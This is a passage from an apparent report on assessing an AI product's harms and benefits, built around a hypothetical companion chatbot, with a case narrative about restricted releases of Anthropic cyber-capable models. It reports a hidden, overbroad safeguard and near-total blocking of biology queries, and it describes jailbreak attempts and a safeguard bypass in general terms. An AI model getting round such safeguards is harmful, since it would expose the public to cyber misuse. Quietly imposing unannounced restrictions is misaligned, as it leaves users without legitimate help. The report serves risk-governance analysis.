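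Benefits may also get a small weight because their number hardly differs between harmful and benign prompts. Multiplying the averages reported for the trees gives about 205 beneficial effects for a harmful prompt and 184 for a benign one, compared with about 211 and 89 harmful effects. The number of benefits therefore does little to help the formula tell the prompts apart, and we would expect a small weight however much people value benefits. F1 fell by at most one percentage point when the researchers randomly shuffled the benefit features, and by between 8 and 12 points when they shuffled the harm features.

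Other fitted weights would be even less suitable for the chatbot. They give almost no weight to low-likelihood effects and the same weight to harms of "significant", "substantial" and "major" extent. A team using them would ignore a badly handled crisis, which affects one user in 5,000, and would treat a death as no worse than a lesser but significant harm. This may matter little for sorting prompts, but it makes the weights useless for deciding whether to release a product.

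Adjusting the weights cannot correct for a harm or benefit that is missing from the tree. When SafetyAnalyst assessed a request for a post urging parents to feed honey to babies, it left out the physical danger to the babies. Human raters found only 54% of the harmful effects and 56% of the beneficial effects it generated plausible.

The language models behind these results, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024, and newer ones have superseded them. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) asked 100 people in the United States to rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts and tested how well AI systems could predict the ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, SafetyAnalyst's average error was 0.361 with weights fitted to the average ratings and 0.311 with weights fitted to each person separately, compared with 0.386 for random guessing. GPT-5, after seeing 100 of a person's ratings,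 had an error of 0.195. Newer models may therefore apply a person's standards better than SafetyAnalyst's formula does, but it is harder to see how they weigh one effect against another.

### Adding up expected value

Despite these problems, there are good reasons to add up benefits and harms. Doing so counts everyone equally, including people who lose out when a company withholds a product. A team that refuses to compare loneliness with a crisis still makes the comparison when it decides whether to release the chatbot, but nobody can check it. If the sum is written down, a critic can replace a figure they dispute and see whether the answer changes.

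The best-known objection to summing benefits and harms is that small benefits to enough people can outweigh a disaster for one. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, discuss an example from the philosopher Alastair Norcross. If a moderate headache counts as any harm, enough headaches must add up to more harm than a premature death. Most people reject this conclusion, however many headaches there are.

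A defender of adding up harms can reply that people accept such trades all the time. If five million people drive to a pharmacy for headache tablets, each with a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal crash, about five of them will die, yet hardly anyone would tell them to stay at home. Beckers and colleagues answer that people treat a small, familiar risk like driving as if it were zero, but exaggerate an equally small risk from something frightening, such as poisonous gas. They propose adjusting the probabilities to match how people treat these risks before adding up the harms.

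This may describe people's reactions well, but it would be a poor rule for the chatbot's makers. If they rounded the risk of a badly handled crisis down to zero, the net result would rise from +5,000 to +15,000, but the same 20 people would still suffer. Beckers and colleagues acknowledge that policymakers have to decide how far to follow people's reactions.

In another of their examples, five patients each need a different organ, and a healthy man called Billy is walking past the hospital. Adding up lives seems to imply that the doctors should kidnap Billy and use his organs. A defender of this method can count further effects, such as the panic when people start avoiding hospitals. But then Billy is safe only because other people would find out, which seems the wrong reason, since he has a claim not to be killed whatever the total.

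### Limits that benefits cannot buy off

Those who treat rights as limits start from claims like Billy's. The 20 users whose crises go badly never agreed to be harmed for other people's comfort, and relief for 20,000 strangers does not compensate them. If the team treats their safety as a limit, it checks whether the chatbot meets that limit before considering any benefits, and it doesn't have to put a monetary value on a death.

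In their framework, Abbas and colleagues subtract from the benefits only those harms that have a defensible price, such as wasted staff time. They set a maximum probability for each severe harm and reject any system that exceeds it, however useful the system may be. By default, a harm is capped in this way if it falls on people who did not accept the risk, or if any price for it would rest on assumptions.

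The chatbot's makers might set a cap of 25 badly handled crises a year per 100,000 users. Their central estimate of 20 is below the cap, but their high estimate of 100 is far above it. Comforting another 50,000 lonely people would improve the total in the first table but would not help the chatbot meet the cap.

A right to be free of all risk would rule out every car and medicine, so in practice someone has to choose a cap on risk, just as they would choose any other weight. But a team can choose the cap before it knows how much money or comfort is at stake, and it can't relax the cap later by finding more customers.

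Rights also conflict, which is a harder problem. The chatbot's memory may help a user's health while it stores private details about an ex-partner. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) starts from the premise that rights are not absolute and that decision-makers must weigh them against each other. In its method, assessors first determine the size of a risk from its likelihood and severity, then apply a balancing test that compares the application's benefits with its potential harms.

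When rights conflict, assessors balance them using the legal idea of proportionality. They ask whether the aim is legitimate, whether the measure can achieve it, whether the measure is necessary, and whether the benefits outweigh the harm to the right. For the chatbot's memory, the aim of comforting users is legitimate, and remembering last week's conversation probably helps. But if the chatbot could comfort users just as well without storing the ex-partner's name and address, storing them isn't necessary, and the team can reject it without weighing benefits against harms. The team couldn't reach this result from the first table, which compares the chatbot only with no chatbot, not with a less intrusive version.

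Ferrigno and colleagues also rank the rights at stake in each scenario. If the scenario infringes the top-ranked right, the next one becomes the preferred right. In their example, a provider trains an AI system on patients' data without consent during a lethal pandemic. Privacy ranks first, but since the system infringes it, public health becomes the preferred right. Infringing the most important right doesn't rule the system out, so the ranking doesn't set a limit in Billy's sense.

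Each preferred right adds points to the score, and each infringed right subtracts them. The number of points is the length of the ranking divided by the right's position in it, so with two rights, the first counts for 2 and the second for 1. If the chatbot's makers rank the ex-partner's privacy above the user's health, the memory feature scores 1 − 2 = −1. If they reverse the ranking, it scores 2 − 1 = +1. The method avoids putting a price on each harm, but the result still depends on how the makers rank the rights by importance.

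### Extra weight for the worst off

The same amount of relief probably matters more to someone who hasn't spoken to anybody for a week than to someone with a slightly dull social life. Philosophers call this view prioritarianism. It gives benefits and harms more weight when they fall on people who are already badly off. This extra weight applies to benefits and harms of any size, whereas a rights limit applies only to severe harms.

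Suppose the chatbot's makers count every effect on a badly-off user twice. The badly-off users include 5,000 of the 20,000 who feel less lonely, half of those who seek care, 4,000 of the 5,000 who become dependent, and everyone whose crisis goes badly. The benefits rise to 32,500 and the harms to 38,000, so the net result falls from +5,000 to −5,500. But if 15,000 of the users who feel less lonely were badly off, the benefits would be 42,500 and the net result +4,500. Giving priority to the worst off could therefore support releasing a product that mainly helps isolated people, so it is not the same as caution.

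The survey by Varadarajan and colleagues gives some reason to expect that the harms will be concentrated among people who recently stayed in a psychiatric hospital. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 users recently left such a hospital and account for 8 of the 20 badly handled crises. Their rate is then 800 per 100,000, far above the cap of 25, even though the average across all users is 20. Abbas and colleagues would reject the chatbot, because they require severe-harm caps to hold for every affected group. They allow a company to offer some customers more speed or convenience, but not more safety.

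Beckers and colleagues instead propose a fixed penalty for policies that disproportionately harm particular groups, which the assessor lists in advance. The penalty applies if the average harm to any listed group exceeds the average for everyone by more than a set amount. In the example, the crises alone caused the former patients an average harm of 4 points, while the average harm for all users is 0.2.

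This protects groups from bearing too much of the harm, whether or not they were badly off to begin with, as when a new freeway harms a middle-class neighbourhood. The penalty also depends heavily on which groups are listed. Beckers and colleagues suggest that the list could include every set of up to five people, but then a single user losing 500 points would trigger the penalty, as would almost any product that can seriously hurt somebody. If every option triggers the penalty, it no longer distinguishes between them, and the assessor can again only add up the benefits and harms.

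It is also hard to decide who is worst off, since a wealthy user may be far lonelier than a poor one. The team must then decide whether effects on badly-off people count twice or ten times as much as effects on others. These difficulties are good reasons to try several weights, but they don't justify weighting everyone equally, which is also a choice.

### Harm measured against a default

So far, this report has measured an effect's size as its difference from the baseline. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) adds another reference point, the default, which is roughly how well off a person can reasonably expect to be. Under its definition, an event harms someone if they end up below the default and the event, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome instead of a better one.

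The default separates harming someone from failing to benefit them. If Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them, Robin is worse off than if he had received them, but Batman hasn't harmed him, because Robin had no reason to expect the clubs. A waiter who gets no tip is harmed in the United States, where waiters rely on tips, but not in a country where nobody expects one.

Their account of causation also covers harms that would have happened anyway. Suppose the chatbot persuades a user to stop taking a medicine, and an internet forum would have persuaded them an hour later. Compared with the baseline, the chatbot made almost no difference, but under this definition it still harmed the user. A team needs the baseline to know how much good it can do by changing the product, but it also needs something like this definition to know what it is answerable for.

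*Quantifying Harm*, by the same researchers, measures harm by taking the lower of two values, the default and the outcome of the alternative, and subtracting the value of the actual outcome. A negative result counts as no harm. The paper argues that this measure explains a preference that expected utility can't. Two treatments for a deadly disease each save 80% of patients. The first cures 60% and leaves the other 40% with the disease, which kills half of them. The second cures 80% and kills 20%. Doctors prefer the first, even though the survival rates are the same. If the default is a cure, the first treatment harms the 16% of patients who die but would have survived on the second, while the second harms all of the 20% it kills.

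Minimising expected harm can also conflict directly with maximising expected utility. A doctor can prescribe medication, which keeps a patient stable without a cure (utility 0.5), or perform surgery, which either cures the patient (utility 1) or kills them (utility 0). If the risk of death is 10%, the options compare as follows:

| | Medication | Surgery | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0.5 | 0.9 | Surgery |
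| Expected harm, if the default is full health | 0.45 | 0.05 | Surgery |
| Expected harm, if the default is the patient's stable condition | 0 | 0.05 | Medication |

(For the middle row, Beckers and colleagues give figures equivalent to 0.5 and 0.1, but their formula produces the ones shown. Surgery is better with either set of figures.) A patient who has lived with the medication for years may regard the stable condition as normal. Of the two treatments, only surgery can leave that patient below this default. Beckers and colleagues see this as a reason not to gamble when a good enough outcome is certain.

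The weakness of this reasoning is clearer when the risk is smaller. If surgery killed one patient in 100,000 and cured all the others, minimising harm would still favour medication, because it treats any risk as worse than none. Richens, Beard and Thompson, whose rival account Beckers and colleagues criticise, avoid this by multiplying harm by a "harm aversion" coefficient and subtracting the result from expected utility. At a 10% risk, surgery would still be better unless the coefficient were above 8. Doubling the harms in the chatbot's table is the same as using a coefficient of 1.

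Beckers and colleagues object that Richens and colleagues measure harm against a default action, which in the example of the deadly disease is to give no treatment. By this measure, a doctor who never treated anyone would harm nobody. A company that took "no chatbot" as its default would also do no harm by withholding the product, even if people would have benefited from it.

But Beckers and colleagues' own choice of default can also be questioned. They argue that if the default is that everyone continues in their current state of health, harvesting Billy's organs harms him, while leaving him alone harms no one. However, the five patients are alive now and will die without the organs, so they too fall below that default, and the definition allows a failure to act to count as a cause. The argument works only if the patients' current state already includes the fact that they are dying.

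Beckers and colleagues regard disagreement about the default as a strength, because it reveals what people are really arguing about. In one of their examples, a diagnostic system is more accurate than doctors overall but misses a patient's operable tumour. The family compares the patient's death with what a human doctor would probably have found, while the hospital considers only the outcomes that were possible under its policy of using the system. The same dispute could arise over the chatbot. Its makers might argue that a useless reply in a crisis was no worse than silence, and the family might argue that anyone who pays for a companion can expect it to recognise despair.

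The choice of which options to compare matters as much as the choice of default. For example, a self-driving car steers into a safety fence and injures its driver, Bob, because hitting a stationary car would have injured him more. If those were the only two options, the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified. But Bob says the car should have alerted him, since he could have swerved around the obstacle. Similarly, a chatbot company could make a bad reply look unavoidable by comparing it only with no reply, when the chatbot could also have connected the user to a person.

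Beckers and colleagues also allow a range of outcomes that count as neither harm nor benefit. For example, if guests at a child's party usually bring a present worth $15 to $20, a present in that range counts as normal. If one point of relief from loneliness is within a user's ordinary ups and downs, the chatbot's largest benefit no longer counts and the net result is −15,000. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* argues that people who measure harms and benefits must justify the threshold at which each becomes significant. The team should therefore explain why one point does or doesn't count.

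### Who should set the weights

Each of these approaches requires someone to choose a number, a ranking or a default, and the operator has an interest in the choice. Abbas and colleagues point out that loosening caps or giving harm less weight makes more systems look acceptable. They argue that the operator should not set these values alone. Depending on the field, regulators, independent overseers or the communities that bear the risk could take part, and the operator should at least publish the values and its reasons for choosing them.

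The choice of weights can matter even when a decision isn't close. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) varied the weights on harm reduction, public preference and cost, and searched for the best package of AI policies under each combination. With equal weights, the best package tended to be one or two popular measures of low to moderate cost. When harm reduction had half the weight and the other two had a quarter each, the best package reduced harm about as much as one chosen for harm reduction alone, but with far fewer measures and at lower cost.

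Li and colleagues suggest that developers could fit SafetyAnalyst's weights to judgements from the customers they serve. Customers know what the product is worth to them, but some of the people it could harm are not customers, such as the ex-partner whose secrets are in the chatbot's memory or a counsellor whose employer replaces them with the app.

A broader survey would include such people, but its average could still mislead. In *PluriHarms*, Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online toxicity tended to rate prompts as more harmful, while more educated, male and liberal participants tended to give lower ratings. Ratings tended to be higher for prompts that involved child harm, self-harm or crime, and lower for those that involved psychological or social harm. If the chatbot's makers based their weights on ratings like these, they might give too little weight to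 dependence, which is a psychological and social harm. The participants also rated prompts rather than a product that someone uses every night for a year.

The team should ask clinicians what a badly handled crisis does to people, and ask current and former users how much relief or dependence matters to them. People outside the company, including some who would never use the app, should have a say in the caps on severe harm. The team should settle all these values before it calculates a total, because otherwise it could adjust them until the chatbot passes.

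Where people still disagree, Abbas and colleagues recommend showing the results for a range of weights. The chatbot's makers could report that, on their estimates, the benefits outweigh the harms only if harms count for less than 1.25 times as much as benefits. They could add that, at equal weights, the benefits outweigh the harms only if there are fewer than 30 badly handled crises a year. A relative who thinks harms should count double could then see why they disagree with the company.

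## Deciding where guardrails are needed

The companion chatbot's makers estimate that it does somewhat more good than harm, with a net result of +5,000 points. If harms count double, the result is −15,000. Both figures describe the chatbot as first designed. The makers can still change the design, restrict who uses it, add protections or decide not to release it.

### Whether to use the system at all

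In *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists memo to American state governments, Nicole Ozer and Brady Hirsch argue that too many leaders accept claims about AI's public benefit at face value. They say these leaders plan how to introduce a system before deciding whether one is appropriate at all. The memo cites a survey in which 59% of state and local government employees said their agency had made an AI application available by 2024. That figure shows how common AI has become in government, but not how many agencies skipped the question of whether to use it.

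An agency that asks how to use an AI system before asking whether to use one compares only different versions of the system. A university that wants to offer a chatbot to students waiting for counselling could spend months choosing a crisis detector without asking whether the same money would pay for another counsellor. By the time someone asks, the university may have signed a contract and told the students, which would make backing out expensive and embarrassing.

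Saying no has a cost too, since the students just keep waiting if the university doesn't hire a counsellor either.

A company whose only product is the chatbot will find it harder to seriously consider not releasing it. Before the pilot, the company could write down which results would stop the release, such as no improvement in loneliness compared with a control group. The founders would then at least have to explain themselves if they ignored those results.

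### The options in order

If the makers go ahead, they have six other kinds of response. The table starts with those that remove the source of a harm and ends with those that deal with its consequences.

| Option | Example for the chatbot | Effects it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Do not build or deploy | The university hires a counsellor instead | Severe harms that no guardrail reduces enough, or benefits that a safer alternative also provides |
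| Redesign | The chatbot stops pleading with users who say goodbye | Harms that arise when the product works as planned |
| Limit users or uses | A contract bars employers from replacing counsellors with the app | Misuse, and harms to a group that the company can identify |
| Add technical checks | Software screens each message for signs of crisis before the chatbot replies | Immediate harms from a single output |
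| Add human review | A trained person takes over some conversations | Rare, serious cases that software judges badly |
| Monitor | The company tracks heavy use and surveys users | Harms that build up slowly, and effects that the team could not estimate |
| Provide remedy | Users get refunds, and outsiders can have their details deleted | Harms that someone can reverse |

The options near the top are usually more reliable. If the chatbot no longer pleads with users, they don't have to notice and resist the pleading. A pop-up that warns about dependence helps only those who read it and act on it. But the options near the top can sacrifice more of the benefit. Removing the chatbot's memory would protect the ex-partner whose secrets it stores, but users would have to explain their lives again every evening. The narrower redesign suggested earlier, a memory that leaves out other people's names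 and addresses, might protect her nearly as well.

Monitoring protects users only if someone acts on the results. The makers could decide in advance to introduce usage limits if more than 5% of users spend over three hours a day in the app. Without such a rule, they could easily read the same figure as a sign that the product is popular.

Some common responses to risk aren't guardrails. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) uses "mitigation" only for measures that reduce the likelihood or severity of harm, which excludes transferring a risk to somebody else. By this standard, liability insurance doesn't mitigate a badly handled crisis, because it changes who pays without making harm to the user less likely or less severe.

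Preventing serious harm usually takes more than one guardrail. Ziosi and colleagues give "no single failure shall cause loss of life" as an example of a safety goal. A crisis detector alone can't meet that goal, because one missed message could lead to a death. The makers could also train the model itself to respond well to despair, so that a user whose message the detector misses still gets a decent reply. The second guardrail helps most when it fails in different cases from the first. If the makers train both on the same standard English examples, both may fail on a message written in slang.

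### Two guardrails and their costs

Suppose the makers add crisis detection, which removes 80% of the harm from badly handled crises but also interrupts some ordinary sad conversations, which reduces the loneliness benefit by 5%. They then add usage limits, which halve dependence but remove another 10% of the original loneliness benefit.

| | No guardrails | Crisis detection | Crisis detection and usage limits |
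|---|---|---|---|
| Users feel less lonely | +20,000 | +19,000 | +17,000 |
| Users seek professional care | +5,000 | +5,000 | +5,000 |
| Users become dependent | −10,000 | −10,000 | −5,000 |
| The chatbot handles a crisis badly | −10,000 | −2,000 | −2,000 |
| Net result, equal weights | +5,000 | +12,000 | +15,000 |
| Net result, harms doubled | −15,000 | 0 | +8,000 |

Without guardrails, the company and a critic who counts harms double disagree about whether to release the chatbot. With both guardrails, the benefits outweigh the harms for both of them, and would for anyone who weighs harms less than about 3.1 times as much as benefits. Good guardrails can therefore help people agree on a release even when they weigh harms differently, which more measurement would not have done.

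The makers should also check each guardrail separately. Crisis detection prevents 8,000 points of harm and removes 1,000 points of benefit. The usage limits prevent 5,000 points of harm and remove 2,000 points of benefit. If the limits reduced dependence by only 15%, they would prevent 1,500 points of harm and still remove 2,000 points of benefit. The chatbot would still have a net benefit of 11,500, so the makers might not notice that the limits did more harm than good. Someone who counts harms double would still want the limits, because the 1,500 points of harm they prevent would count as 3,000.

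Guardrails can't make up for a product that doesn't work. If the chatbot has no effect on loneliness, as the UBC trial found for a similar chatbot, then at equal weights both guardrails only raise the net result from −15,000 to −2,000.

### Residual risk

After both guardrails, 7,000 points of harm remain. If the remaining crises are as bad as the original ones, this means four badly handled crises a year instead of 20, and 2,500 dependent users instead of 5,000. The assessment should state the remaining risk in people as well as points, because "four people a year" is harder for whoever decides whether to accept the risk to approve without careful thought.

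An 80% reduction would cut the makers' high estimate of badly handled crises from 100 to 20, below the cap of 25 per 100,000 users from the previous section. But the cap also has to hold for every group. Among the 1,000 former psychiatric patients in the earlier example, the same reduction would cut badly handled crises from 8 to 1.6, or 160 per 100,000, more than six times the cap. To meet the cap for this group, the makers would have to prevent about 97% of badly handled crises.

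The makers could exclude former patients, but that would take the chatbot away from people who may badly want company at night. It would also require asking every new user about their psychiatric history, and many would lie. The makers could instead offer former patients a version with trained staff on call, or accept that they can't yet serve this group safely.

The 80% is the share of harm prevented, not the detector's accuracy, and it is also uncertain. A detector might catch 98% of crisis messages in a test but prevent only 80% of the harm, because some users ignore the helpline number that appears. The makers would have to follow up with real users to measure how much harm it prevents.

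### Harms that guardrails cause

A crisis detector can turn away people who need help. Suppose a chatbot has 20 million conversations a year, of which 3,000 contain a crisis message. A detector that catches 98% of those and wrongly flags only 1% of the others would raise about 2,900 correct alarms and 200,000 false ones, so about one in 69 flagged conversations would involve a crisis.

If every alarm ends the conversation and displays a helpline number, the chatbot will cut users off about 200,000 times a year when they are merely sad. Some users will learn to hide how bad they feel, and the detector will then miss them when they are in danger. Sending all flagged conversations to human reviewers would avoid the abrupt endings, but at five minutes each, this would take about ten full-time staff. It would also let strangers read some of the most private things users have written.

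The makers could respond to alarms less drastically. The chatbot could stay in the conversation, ask directly whether the user is safe, and offer to connect them with a person. A user who set off a false alarm would then face one awkward question. The makers can therefore reduce the harm a guardrail does without making the detector more accurate.

Usage limits cause a different problem, because they affect the heaviest users. These include people who have become dependent, but also people who have nobody else and are having an unusually bad week. A limit that closes the app at midnight could cut someone off in the middle of a crisis. The makers should at least suspend the limit whenever the crisis detector raises an alarm. They should also test the two guardrails together, since separate tests wouldn't reveal the conflict.

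### Thresholds that apply whatever the benefits

For the gravest harms, developers and governments sometimes set a threshold in advance. A system that crosses it must have certain guardrails, however useful it is. Canada's federal government uses a broader version, in which a questionnaire score determines the safeguards for automated decisions. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced.

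*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of threshold. A compute threshold depends on how much computation went into training a model. It works as a first filter, though many other things contribute to a model's risks. A capability threshold depends on what the model can do, such as help a novice make a biological weapon. Evaluators can test for this, but capability is an imperfect proxy for harm. A risk threshold depends on the likelihood and size of the harm itself, which is what people care about, but estimates for rare or new catastrophes can be too wide to give a clear line.

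Raman and colleagues' definition of intolerable risks covers sudden disasters as well as severe harm to human rights, inequality, economic loss and unwelcome changes to social values. They argue that focusing narrowly on future weapons would neglect harms such as large-scale discrimination. They recommend comparing each risk with an appropriate base case and involving several groups of stakeholders in setting the thresholds. They also want a margin of safety for errors in the estimates. For example, if the chatbot's makers consider 25 badly handled crises a year intolerable, they might require stronger guardrails once their estimate reaches 15.

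### A threshold for cyberattacks

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, try to turn companies' differently worded thresholds into a common measure. For cyberattacks, they calculate the harm that an AI model adds in a year:

added harm = the sum, over all types of attack, of (attempts × chance of success × harm per success, with AI) − (the same product without AI)

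They then multiply the result by an exposure factor for the release condition, meaning who gets access to the model and how. Public access has a factor of 1.

Phishing, in which attackers trick people into giving up their passwords, shows how the calculation works. Anterola and colleagues start from 80 million attempts a year without AI and assume that AI adds 20%, or 16 million. If 12% of the added attempts succeed and each success costs $10,000, the added harm is $19.2 billion. They keep the success rate of the original 80 million attempts at 10%, the rate without AI. If existing attackers also used AI and reached 12%, the added harm would be $35.2 billion.

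They apply the method to ten types of attack, using a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. They compare the totals with $1 billion a year, a figure taken from a California law on catastrophic AI risks.

| Release condition | Exposure factor | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download and modify the model | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public access through the company's servers | 1 | $67.9 billion |
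| Public access with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Access for vetted users only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

The factor for vetted access depends on the attacker, because a petty criminal would rarely pass an identity check, but a government's hackers could pose as a legitimate company. Although vetted access comes out below $1 billion, Anterola and colleagues conclude that only internal use clearly falls within the acceptable range. Vetted access could be enough if independent audits confirmed that the checks work that well.

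They warn that the inputs are their own illustrative assumptions and that nobody should base a release decision on them without independent validation. The exposure factors have no cited source. All the dollar figures start from an estimate that cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The California figure also refers to a single incident, whereas theirs are annual totals made up mostly of small crimes.

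The calculation also barely distinguishes dangerous models from weaker ones. Of the $67.9 billion, $49.65 billion comes from common crimes such as phishing and fraudulent business emails. The total is still $49.9 billion for a model that never completes Anterola and colleagues' main test, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, so public access to that model would fail the $1 billion standard almost as badly. They therefore base their proposed threshold on the simulated attack instead of the dollar figures, and would require stronger safeguards for any model that can complete it at all within a fixed computing budget. No model did so before 2026. Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two.

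The evidence on biological weapons was judged too thin to set a numerical threshold, so thresholds may help a team least where the possible harm is greatest.

### What thresholds leave out

A model that can break into software can also help its owners find and repair the flaws. Anterola and colleagues count the harm from break-ins but, as they acknowledge, assign no value to the repairs. To test how much this matters, they suppose that AI-assisted defence prevents part of the added harm from common crimes. If it prevents half, the total falls from $67.9 billion to $43.1 billion, and if it prevents all of it, $18.25 billion remains. Their conclusion about public access still holds, but the test covers only benefits to cyber defence and leaves out benefits to medical research and ordinary programming.

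Leaving out benefits is partly deliberate, for the same reasons as the caps on severe harm. But it could keep a useful system from people it would make safer. For example, if a hospital could have used the model to find a flaw before an attacker did, withholding the model contributed to the harm.

Raman and colleagues leave environmental harm outside their scope, but they say that anyone who calls it intolerable should also evaluate the trade-off between risks and benefits. The same reasoning seems to apply to other harms, at least when a team chooses how to get below a threshold. On the central estimate for Mythos Preview, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access to reach the $1 billion threshold. A company could try to do this by vetting users or by blocking dangerous requests. It could reasonably choose whichever preserves more of the benefit,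 since the threshold would limit the harm either way.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

Anthropic faced this choice with Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available. It gave access to partners such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers found them. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic planned to delay a wider release until it had safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and to try those safeguards first on a less risky model.

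Anterola and colleagues point out that Anthropic's safety policy had no threshold for cyberattacks, whereas OpenAI's did. When GPT-5.5 crossed OpenAI's threshold, OpenAI responded with safeguards and a programme for trusted users. Anthropic imposed the tighter restriction, although no threshold required it. A company can clearly act without a threshold, but outsiders then have no way to predict or check what it will do.

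Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence and separates finding software flaws from exploiting them. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at building working exploits, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Its advantage in finding flaws was less clear. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that the capabilities weren't just hype, and that wide access would probably have forced organisations to patch software much faster to avoid more successful attacks. This supports the decision to restrict access, at least until better safeguards existed.

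The restricted release also had large benefits. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June, and announces access for about 150 more organisations. Not all of the benefit came from the new model. Epoch AI notes that the partners also spent far more on searching than before, and that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget.

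On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, but has more safeguards. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the company released it then largely because it had become more confident in its guardrails. Separate AI systems called classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that, at launch, such requests went to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, which couldn't complete the high-risk ones. The user still got an answer, so a false alarm did less harm than a refusal would have.

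Anthropic reported that the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but some users were affected much more. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), so a biologist got little from the new model while most programmers hardly noticed the safeguards. Anthropic knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but it judged that misuse could be catastrophic and that waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed everyone else's access by weeks or months. In August it released an update that reduced the biology fallbacks by about 85%.

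Another safeguard was harder to defend. Fortune (2026) reported that it restricted work on developing advanced language models and that users weren't told when it took effect. Anthropic estimated that it affected about 0.03% of traffic, but after criticism the company made it visible and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Users who don't know about a guardrail can't work around it or report its mistakes, and they may rely on a worse answer as if it were the model's best.

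Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the classifiers block many requests that are probably harmless as a deliberate margin of safety, so that a user who slips past them in a minor way reaches only the harmless requests near the boundary. At launch, Anthropic reported that the classifiers had stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of hacking tasks, though the testers hadn't tried to evade them. Outside testers had also spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviour. But Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test, and Anthropic said that preventing universal jailbreaks completely was probably impossible. The company therefore released the model knowing that some risk remained. To help detect attacks that got through, it required all users' data to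 be retained for 30 days, a guardrail that reduced users' privacy.

Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed the safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and demonstrate how to exploit one of them.

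Anthropic and the government disagreed about how much residual risk was acceptable. Anthropic tested weaker models, including some from other companies, and found that they could identify the same flaws and produce the same demonstration. By that comparison, the bypass added little or no danger. Anthropic argued that recalling models over such narrow bypasses would halt almost all new releases across the industry. The company had an interest in that conclusion, but its comparison with other models is the right kind of evidence. The government's letter gave no specifics about its concern, so outsiders can't tell whether it had stronger evidence.

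The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day. Bove (2026) calls the result a fragile truce in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. A new classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. The guardrail therefore inconvenienced programmers to block a technique that, by the company's own account, had revealed nothing dangerous. Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. One proposed criterion is how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow.

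Anthropic later loosened the cyber safeguards. With Fable 5.1, users of its coding tool could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session, partly because Anthropic now let the public model find software flaws but not write exploits for them. This boundary fits Epoch AI's evidence better than the original did, because the clearest jump in ability was in writing exploits, and defenders need to find flaws before they can fix them. Security professionals who need the blocked abilities can apply for one of three levels of vetted access, which Anthropic introduced in October 2026.

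## Fitting the assessment into product development

If the chatbot's makers assess it only in the week before launch, they will probably approve it whatever they find. By then they have built the product, hired support staff and promised investors a date. The strongest guardrails, such as redesigning a feature or building something else, are also cheapest before anyone has written any code. The makers therefore need several smaller assessments, each early enough to change a particular decision. A small company could divide them like this:

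| Stage | What to assess | Who does it | Record | Decision it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | Whether people need the chatbot, and what else could help them | Founders, a clinician and some lonely adults | Two pages on purpose, alternatives and main harms | Starting development |
| Roadmap | All the planned features together | Product manager, with support and marketing staff | List of effects, estimates and caps on severe harm | Funding a feature or entering a market |
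| Feature design | The effects of one feature, such as memory | Designers and developers | Work items with tests | Building the feature as planned |
| Pre-release review | Test results and residual risk for the whole product | Someone outside the product team | Signed assessment with conditions | The launch |
| Release | What happens to the first users | Support manager and a clinician | Monthly log of incidents and survey results | Admitting more users |
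| Change of model or use | Differences from the version already assessed | Product manager, then the reviewer | Dated revision | The update or the new contract |
| Retirement | What users lose, and what happens to their data | Founders and support manager | Closure plan | Switching the chatbot off on the planned date |

### The concept and the roadmap

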